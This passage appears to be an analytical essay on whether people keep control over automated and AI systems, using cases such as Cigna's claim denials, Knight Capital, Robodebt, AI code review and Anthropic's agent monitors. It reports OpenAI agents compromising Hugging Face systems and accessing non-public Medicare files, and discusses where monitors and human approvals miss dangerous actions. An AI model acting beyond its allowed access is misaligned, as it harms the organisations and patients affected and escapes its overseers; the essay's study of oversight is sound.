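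An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is better suited to isolating the effect of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

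Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of these cases wrong. The review cautions against applying the figures directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated. Its error rate of 12 in 40 was also very high.

Other studies give more reason to trust experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, online workers did tasks in which they had little stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

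So human review can be useful, but a firm has to check whether its reviewers are catching the errors instead of assuming that they are, even if they are experts.

### Testing the reviewers

A firm can plant known errors among the requests and count how many its reviewers catch, as Mitchell et al. and Reid et al. both recommend. By the same sampling formula, if a reviewer catches all 59 planted errors, the firm can be 95% confident that she misses fewer than 5% of errors like those.

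If the firm plants only misspelt figures, a reviewer may score very well and still miss most conceptual errors of the kind Beck's participants missed. A firm can only plant errors it has thought of, so it should also give experts plenty of time to re-examine some real decisions.

Review times are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Review times can reveal when a review was too short for the reviewer to have checked the work, but they are less useful for telling good reviews from bad ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly.

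Interfaces can also make it harder or easier to disagree. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, tired reviewers will approve more. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Reviewers then do the same work whether they agree or not, and the firm gets a record of what they would have decided without the machine. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that close monitoring of reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge staff performance.

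### Three hundred thousand signatures

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how this worked at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. A system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off on the denials in batches.

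Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. That comes to about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, a person can take in 12 bits in 1.2 seconds, or about a dozen letters of English.

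Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

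Every denial had a doctor's signature, so if each signature counts as one human input, the ratio was 1, ten times the ratio in the hypothetical office. If Cigna had let the software send the denials unsigned, the ratio would have been 0, but patients would presumably have received much the same decisions. If the doctors signed whatever the system sent them, their approvals didn't carry any information in Shannon's sense either.

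People at Cigna did exercise control, by writing the list. In 2014, officials considered adding a test for nerve damage. They estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. That one decision affected far more money than any doctor's signature. Cigna may have had firm control over what it paid, but patients lost the independent medical judgement that the signature was supposed to provide.

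Some of the denials were certainly wrong, though none of this proves that most were. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so the appeals it received could not reliably show how many of the other denials were wrong.

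A random audit would have been a much better check. If a doctor needed 15 minutes to read a patient's file, a random sample of 299 files would take about 75 hours, less time than Cigna's doctors spent signing. If every denial in the sample had been justified, Cigna could have shown that fewer than 1% of denials were wrong, provided the reviewing doctor could recognise an unjustified one. Each patient might still have a legal right to an individual review, which a sample can't replace.

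Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend the complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed for at least some plaintiffs, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The ruling did not decide whether the accusations were true.

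Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to the complaint that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members.

### What a record must contain

The judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients of other insurers also have difficulty proving that an algorithm handled their claims, and some of those companies deny that one did, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. Patients can't tell from a doctor's signature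 on a letter whether the doctor or a program made the decision.

Auditability, people's ability to find out what was decided, why and with what effect, therefore depends on what the firm recorded at the time. A usable record needs at least the following:

| What the record contains | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|
| Every decision, each with its own number | To draw a random sample and notice gaps |
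| The information available to the machine at the time | To judge the decision without hindsight |
| The software version, instructions and settings in force | To find other decisions with the same fault |
| The individual agent, its named owner and every handover | To trace a mistake to its origin and to someone responsible |
| The action taken and what happened afterwards | To catch decisions that looked sound but turned out badly |
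| What a human reviewer saw, how long she spent and what she decided | To tell a review from a signature |

The row about agents is hard to fill in because, as Reid and colleagues point out, several agents may act through one shared account, or one agent may serve several people without logging whom each task was for. They recommend giving each agent a permanent identity, because a reader can't tell copies of a model apart if the record names only the model. When one agent passes work to another, the record should show in plain language what the task was, which agent sent it and which received it.

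Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which can help a checker understand what happened. But the written reasoning may not match what caused the action, so it can't replace a log of the action. Separate software should keep that log where the agents can't access it, and the firm should compare it with an outside source. If the log lists 5,000 refunds and the bank paid 5,200, the auditor can tell that 200 are missing from the log without reading the entries.

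A complete record can still be too complicated to use, especially when many agents contributed to one result. Reid and colleagues suggest a test in which the firm picks some finished jobs and asks reviewers to work out from the records what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. The firm then measures how often the reviewers get it right, how long they take, and which handovers they miss.

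## Can people still change the outcome in time?

A reviewer who finds a bad decision in the records can change its outcome only if some of the harm is still to come. For any one decision, people are fast enough if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is permanent

The time people need to stop a decision and the time they have are both counted from the moment it takes effect. Suppose a software agent orders 10,000 unwanted chairs, and the supplier will ship them 24 hours later. Staff notice the order after 6 hours, spend 2 hours working out what happened, wait 10 hours for a manager's decision and take 1 hour to reach the supplier. They cancel with 5 hours to spare. If the manager is away for the weekend, the chairs ship before staff can cancel, even if everyone else works just as fast.

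The number of machine decisions can affect the deadline, although it is not part of this condition. A firm that can absorb 10,000 bad decisions has ten hours to respond if its machines make 1,000 an hour, and ten seconds if they make 1,000 a second. When the harm comes from a single decision, such as approving an unsafe bridge, the deadline depends on when construction starts, not on how many other designs the machine approves that day.

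A team can also be fast enough on average and still be late too often. Suppose a team takes 20 minutes on average, and its chance of finishing in the next minute stays the same however long it has been working. It will miss a 45-minute deadline about one time in ten.

Responding quickly helps only if people have the power to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough influence to make a difference. They warn that firms can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

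### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital had an hour and a half of warning before a software fault cost it more than $460 million. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. That server still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted filled shares and didn't retest the program, which no longer stopped. The new code reused a marker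 that had once switched Power Peg on, so any order with that marker now started Power Peg on the eighth server.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Anyone could have read one in a few seconds, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff generally ignored them. To understand one, a reader would also have had to know that Power Peg was obsolete and wonder why it appeared in an error from a live system.

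Over roughly the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That is about 1,500 trades a second, or nearly 19,000 for each order. Knight's eventual loss came to about $10 million per minute of trading.

Senior staff noticed an enormous position building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened. But the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen showed positions but not their limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

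Then they made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused Power Peg to start running on those too. Any count of human input would include this removal as a correction.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the router once they knew it was sending unwanted orders, even before they found the cause. But Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

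### Deciding before the emergency

Market circuit breakers let people decide long in advance when trading should stop. US exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, though neither halt applies near the end of the day. At 20%, trading stops until the next day. People chose these percentages, and a machine compares the index with them. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

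A circuit breaker helps with both sides of the timing condition. It detects a problem and stops trading almost instantly, and the pause gives people 15 minutes to think. Like a thermostat setting, the threshold is a single number that people can choose when the market is calm, and it can affect millions of later decisions.

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and owed about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. At the average rate these positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. No person could have reacted in time, but a program could have, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

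A threshold works only if it measures what goes wrong. A market-wide circuit breaker would have been little use against a fault in 154 stocks. Knight also had a control that limited the price of an order to within 9.5% of the best price on the market. It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 orders had, and it could not stop a large number of orders at ordinary prices. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, almost any threshold on that comparison would have caught the fault.

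People also tend to write thresholds for failures they have already seen. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend drill. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. It later paid $12 million to settle charges over its 2012 losses. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

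A badly chosen threshold can itself cause harm. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading when a major share index moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night and acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before a halt can trap them.

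Four days was enough time to replace a bad rule, but a bad trade has to be stopped much sooner. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which halts or changes individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch a system over days or weeks and redesign or retrain it. A circuit breaker automates the real-time oversight, so people only have to be fast enough for the systemic kind, as long as the machine works and they keep checking whether its threshold still makes sense.

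### Weeks before anyone noticed

A threshold helps only if someone learns that something has happened, and two incidents in 2026 show how long that can take. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has acknowledged that in July 2026 its models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack ended on 13 July. Fortune (2026), using dates from Hugging Face, says it began on 9 July, while other accounts say 11 July.

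Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day but did not realise until 20 July that its own models were responsible, according to software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained.

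OpenAI did not notice its part in the attack until a week after it ended, so even a perfect stop button would have been pressed too late. Hugging Face knew about the attack earlier, but it did not run the agents, so it could only defend its own systems.

In the other incident, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates this to 18 June, when it was already 19 June in Australia. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, by writing to a publicly available e-mail address. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a fuller timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

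| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

The agency took five days to find the e-mail and confirm what it said. If it had done both within an hour, it would still have been 83 days late. Most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the access, and most of the rest came before OpenAI sent the e-mail. The agency's own monitoring could have made up for both delays, but it had missed the access too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

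How much the delay mattered depends on what the agent saw. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. If the agent had read them, some of the harm would have been immediate and permanent, because nobody can undo a disclosure. Early notice could still have let the agency close the gap and warn patients.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company would now report breaches before it fully understood them. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"* reports his claim that real-time monitoring had let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. If so, OpenAI has become much faster at noticing and reporting breaches, though it did not prevent this one.

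### What a stop button can do

A stop button only lets a person choose between stopping the machine and letting it run, so it can convey at most one bit at a time, compared with five for the thermostat's dial. Pressing it deals with many different faults in the same way, by stopping the machine. That is enough in some emergencies, but a householder with only an off switch on a winter night must choose between the wrong temperature and no heating.

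Stopping a system also has to leave things in a state that people can tolerate. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air the way a lift can stop at the next floor and open its doors. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions and had to get rid of them at whatever price the market offered. Similarly, stopping a software agent halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave both the old and new databases incomplete.

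Engineers can often create a tolerable state in advance by having the agents move the records in small batches and keep the old copy until someone has checked the new one. This takes extra work and storage, which seem wasted until someone has to stop the agents.

Even a button that works perfectly loses force as people come to depend on the machine. Suppose a hospital uses software to assign beds, and a member of staff suspects a serious fault. Let p be the probability that she is right, H the harm if a real fault continues, and S the cost of stopping. If she wants to minimise the expected cost, and stopping prevents all of the harm, she should stop the software when:

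p × H > S

With hypothetical figures, and H fixed at $1 million, the cost of stopping determines how sure she has to be:

| The hospital's position | Cost of stopping (S) | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|
| Staff still use paper forms alongside the software | $10,000 | more than 1% |
| The forms are gone and half the bed managers have left | $500,000 | more than 50% |
| Other hospitals' systems also rely on the software | $2 million | stopping is never worth it |

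In the middle row, she has to investigate until she is more than half sure before acting, and the fault continues while she does. Dependence therefore lengthens the time people need to decide, even if the button still works in a second. In the last row, the hospital will put up with a fault it knows about.

As a hospital depends more on the software, a fault may do more harm because it would affect more patients. If the harm from a fault (H) and the damage from stopping the software (S) both double, the person deciding whether to press the stop button needs to be as sure of a fault as before. So dependence makes the button a weaker safeguard only when S grows faster than H. A hospital can slow the growth of S by keeping some bed managers and practising without the software, although the practice costs money every year and a rival may save money by skipping it.

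Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also give human dependence and the difficulty of detecting trouble as reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. They do not treat delegation itself as permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The hospital's paper forms are one such way of getting the work done.

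### Operators out of practice

Keeping operators employed doesn't ensure that they can still take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate a process partly because they consider operators unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking control when the machine fails.

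An operator who used to run a plant by hand gets little practice once a machine runs it, so her skills fade and she finds it harder to recall knowledge she seldom uses. Yet the machine is most likely to hand over control when something unusual has gone wrong, and she then needs more skill than she did before the plant was automated. She also has to work out what state the plant is in, which she would already know if she had been running it herself.

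A more reliable machine can make this worse. If it fails once a year instead of once a week, its operator may have forgotten what she learned the last time she took over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant bring skills from years of manual work, which later operators won't have.

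Simulators can help, but trainers can only simulate faults they have thought of. Regular periods of manual work keep up general skills, but they sacrifice some of the speed that made the machine attractive.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) tests part of this argument at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After the introduction, doctors used AI in some examinations but not others. The study compares only examinations without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

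That fits Bainbridge's claim, and the change appeared strikingly soon among experienced doctors. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop. It also measured only routine work without the machine and did not test whether doctors could take over from a machine that had just failed, which is harder and was Bainbridge's main worry.

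### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether someone should get a loan. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
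- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment has moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Some papers from 2026 still give the original date of August 2026 for the first group.

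The list covers every step in the timing condition, from noticing to acting. It also requires more than a stop button. The system must halt in a "safe state", because stopping can be dangerous. But Article 14 sets no time limit. It requires oversight to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so the developer has to work out how quickly an overseer must be able to respond. A developer could provide every item on the list, and the overseer might still need an hour to stop harm that becomes permanent in a minute.

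Article 14 largely removes this problem for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A slow reviewer therefore delays the decision, whereas a system with only a stop button carries on until someone presses it. Two tired reviewers could still confirm a false match.

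## Has control fallen where the ratio fell?

If a falling ratio of human input to machine decisions is a sign that people are losing control, records from before and after the ratio fell should show some loss of control. An Australian welfare scheme, a software company's code reviews, Anthropic's programming agents and airliners all provide evidence, though few of the records are complete. For each case, we need to know how human input changed, how machine output changed, and whether people could still get the outcomes they wanted. We can't judge the outcomes by counting human acts again, because that would make the claim that control falls with the ratio true by definition.

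### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The Department of Human Services proposed it, and it began as a pilot in 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. It automated work that had involved staff. According to Information Age, the scheme aimed to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. By the weeks before Christmas 2016, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal.

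If the scheme met its aim, the number of debt notices rose about 52-fold while human checks fell from perhaps one per debt to almost none. At the old pace, staff would have needed a year to check each week's notices.

Many notices were wrong because the program spread a person's yearly earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, while welfare payments depend on what the person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. The program records her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight. If each dollar of income should have cut her benefit by 50 cents, the program calculates a debt of $500 a fortnight, or $6,500 in total, although she owes nothing. For someone who earned the same wage all year, averaging would have given the correct result.

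The government also failed to reach its own goal, which is the test in Chin and colleagues' definition of control. *Robodebt*, a page published by the Australian Greens, a political party, gives suggested savings of $1.5 billion and debts of $1.7 billion raised against 453,000 people. According to the page, the royal commission put the scheme's net cost at $565 million after refunds and other expenses. On these figures, the government was about $2 billion worse off than it had planned. The net cost is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on how many people approved the notices, but it doesn't show what share of the notices were wrong.

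The Robodebt scheme ran for years before a court found it unlawful in late 2019, and it ended in 2020. These dates come from the Australian Government's ministerial statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which counts more than 500,000 victims. At 20,000 notices a week, the department could send 453,000 in 23 weeks, so a correction that takes three years can come after nearly all the harm is done.

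But ministers could have ended the scheme at any time. In the same statement, a later government of a rival party accused them of dismissing or ignoring warnings for almost five years. The Australian Government also said, in its response to the commission, that the department targeted most victims after the scheme's "probable illegality" had become apparent. The people who could override the program didn't do so, and it was the recipients who lost control, because their debt notices didn't explain how the program had calculated the amount.

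It's also unclear how much staff would have helped. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". But staff ordered to average people's incomes would have sent the same wrong notices by hand, though only about a fiftieth as many, which gives some support to Naito's proposed cap on machine output.

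Anyone who compared the planned number of debts with the planned number of human checks could have predicted the fall in the ratio. Watching only the notices going out would have given little or no warning. According to LSJ, there were already reports of struggling families receiving debt notices by the Christmas when the number of notices passed 20,000 a week.

### Three times the code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the product.

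By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. Reviewers had to deal with all of the growth in pull requests, though He and colleagues attribute only part of it to AI, with a main estimate of a 1.46-fold increase per developer.

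Multiplying the growth in volume by the share of pull requests that got each kind of review gives roughly these numbers:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The ratio of human input to machine output, measured by written human reviews per pull request, fell by almost half, even though people commented on about two thirds more changes than before. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Automated reviewers reviewed many of those changes, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

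The ratio probably fell further if we count the machine work that went into each change. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. But spending is a rough measure of machine output, and the study didn't count the instructions developers gave their tools.

It's much harder to tell whether the company lost control of its code. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and his colleagues take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out hidden costs.

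Revert rates are a weak measure of control because developers can undo only the faults they notice. Suppose 4% of changes are bad and developers notice and undo half of them, for a revert rate of 2%. If the share of bad changes doubles to 8% and developers catch only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%, but three times as many bad changes stay in the product. A company that starts reviewing less of its code could easily move from the first situation to the second.

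Developers may also repair a bad change instead of undoing it. The study estimates that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without it, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could have repaired old faults or new ones. To look for new ones, He and colleagues checked what developers did in the week after merging a change. After an AI-written change, they were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they may have been busier. The longest period checked was two weeks, so this test would miss faults that took longer to appear, as well as faults that a colleague fixed.

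The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't just split the same work into smaller pieces. But the company presumably wanted better software, not just more pull requests, and nobody measured how much the extra code accomplished.

The evidence is clearer that careful review was under strain. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of the process. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered more because many changes now skipped this kind of review. People could examine a smaller share of what the company released, but we can't tell from the study whether the software got worse.

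### When a program replaces the approver

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions but interrupt it more often, so a fall in approvals could mean less supervision or just a different kind. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In those sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about 10 actions by the agent.

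A typical prompt from a novice led to five actions, and one from an expert led to 12. Experts therefore had a lower ratio of prompts to actions, about 0.08 compared with 0.2. But 28% to 33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15% of novices' sessions. When a session ran into trouble, novices were also about three times as likely to give up without having produced any code.

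This is the opposite of what we would expect if a low ratio meant poor control. But it compares different users rather than following the same people as their ratio falls. A Claude model also judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user who wrote clear, confident messages might have scored well on both.

The sample also leaves out non-interactive use, where the ratio is probably lowest. Only 5% of the sessions were mainly for testing code or managing other agents, and Anthropic doesn't report the two separately, so the figure doesn't measure how much people have shifted from supervising one agent to supervising many.

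In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a program decides which of the agent's actions can go ahead, instead of asking the user. To compare the program with human approval, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The program blocked 89% of the same commands:

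| | Program blocked the command | Program allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A firm that used both the testers and the program would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the program alone. Replacing the testers with the program would have cut human approvals to almost zero and stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands.

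The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell during their sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They still answered every request, so the ratio of human answers to requests stayed at 1 throughout this decline.

These people were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It reports supporting evidence from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the sample excluded unflagged sessions, so the program may not explain the whole difference.

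Auto mode blocks actions that Anthropic considers dangerous, which may differ from those a user would reject. Users can switch back to manual approval, and the agent does so automatically after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users therefore keep some control over how actions are approved, as well as over the agent's work.

Human involvement also tends to fall as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, people appeared to have some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. If a developer trained an agent to ask fewer questions, human input would fall even if users were just as willing to supervise.

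### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic also runs agents on a much larger scale inside the company. About 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another system checked for problems afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most urgent cases.

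Over the month, that comes to about 220 cases that go to people, or one for every 4.5 million decisions. This is much lower than the full ratio of human input to machine decisions, because staff also give the agents tasks and review their work in other ways. Each case can also contain many decisions, so people see more decisions than cases.

The ratio has probably fallen, because Claude now leads far more of Anthropic's research and development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the share had risen to 26% from almost nothing at the start of the year. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost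 certainly overstates the productivity gain.

None of these figures measures whether staff have lost control. A low block rate could mean that agents rarely attempt dangerous actions or that the monitor misses most of them. Similarly, if the second system's automated review wrongly dismissed one flagged transcript in 1,000, people would not see about 100 serious cases a week, twice as many as they receive. The company would need an independent check of some dismissed cases to know whether this was happening.

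### Airliners

Airline safety is easier to measure, because an airliner crash is almost impossible to miss. Airliners have become more automated over several decades, and most cockpits that once had two pilots and a flight engineer now have only the pilots. Suppose a flight computer adjusts the controls ten times a second for eight hours while the pilots enter 200 instructions. The computer makes 288,000 adjustments, so the ratio of instructions to adjustments is about 0.0007. Pilots on a much older aircraft would have made many more of the adjustments themselves.

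Flying became much safer over the same period. From March 2009 until January 2025, when a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, no crash of a US airliner killed more than one person. Automation doesn't account for all of the improvement, since better engines, weather forecasts, training and accident investigations also helped. But given this record, it's hard to argue that a falling ratio by itself leads to a loss of control.

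The average can still hide rare failures of the kind Bainbridge described. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly manually. They stalled an aircraft that was still able to fly, and all 228 people on board died.

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software acting on faulty sensor readings repeatedly pushed their noses down. On the first aircraft, the captain countered the software more than 20 times. Human input rose sharply, but the crew could not regain control, so a high ratio can also be a sign that people are losing control.

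After the second crash, regulators grounded the aircraft around the world, and the US kept it out of service for 20 months. The pilots had been too late to save either flight, but people outside the cockpit could still prevent a third crash, partly because grounding an aircraft is safe and airlines had others to fly. Neither condition held for the Cigna patients or Robodebt recipients, who had already received their bills.

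### Where the cases fall

These cases don't support a simple link between the ratio and control:

| | Control fell or was poor | Too little evidence | Control held or improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratio fell** | Robodebt's recipients | The software company; Anthropic's internal agents | Airliners overall; Claude Code's auto mode, for dangerous commands |
| **Ratio held** | Testers late in a Claude Code session; Cigna's signed denials | | None among these cases |

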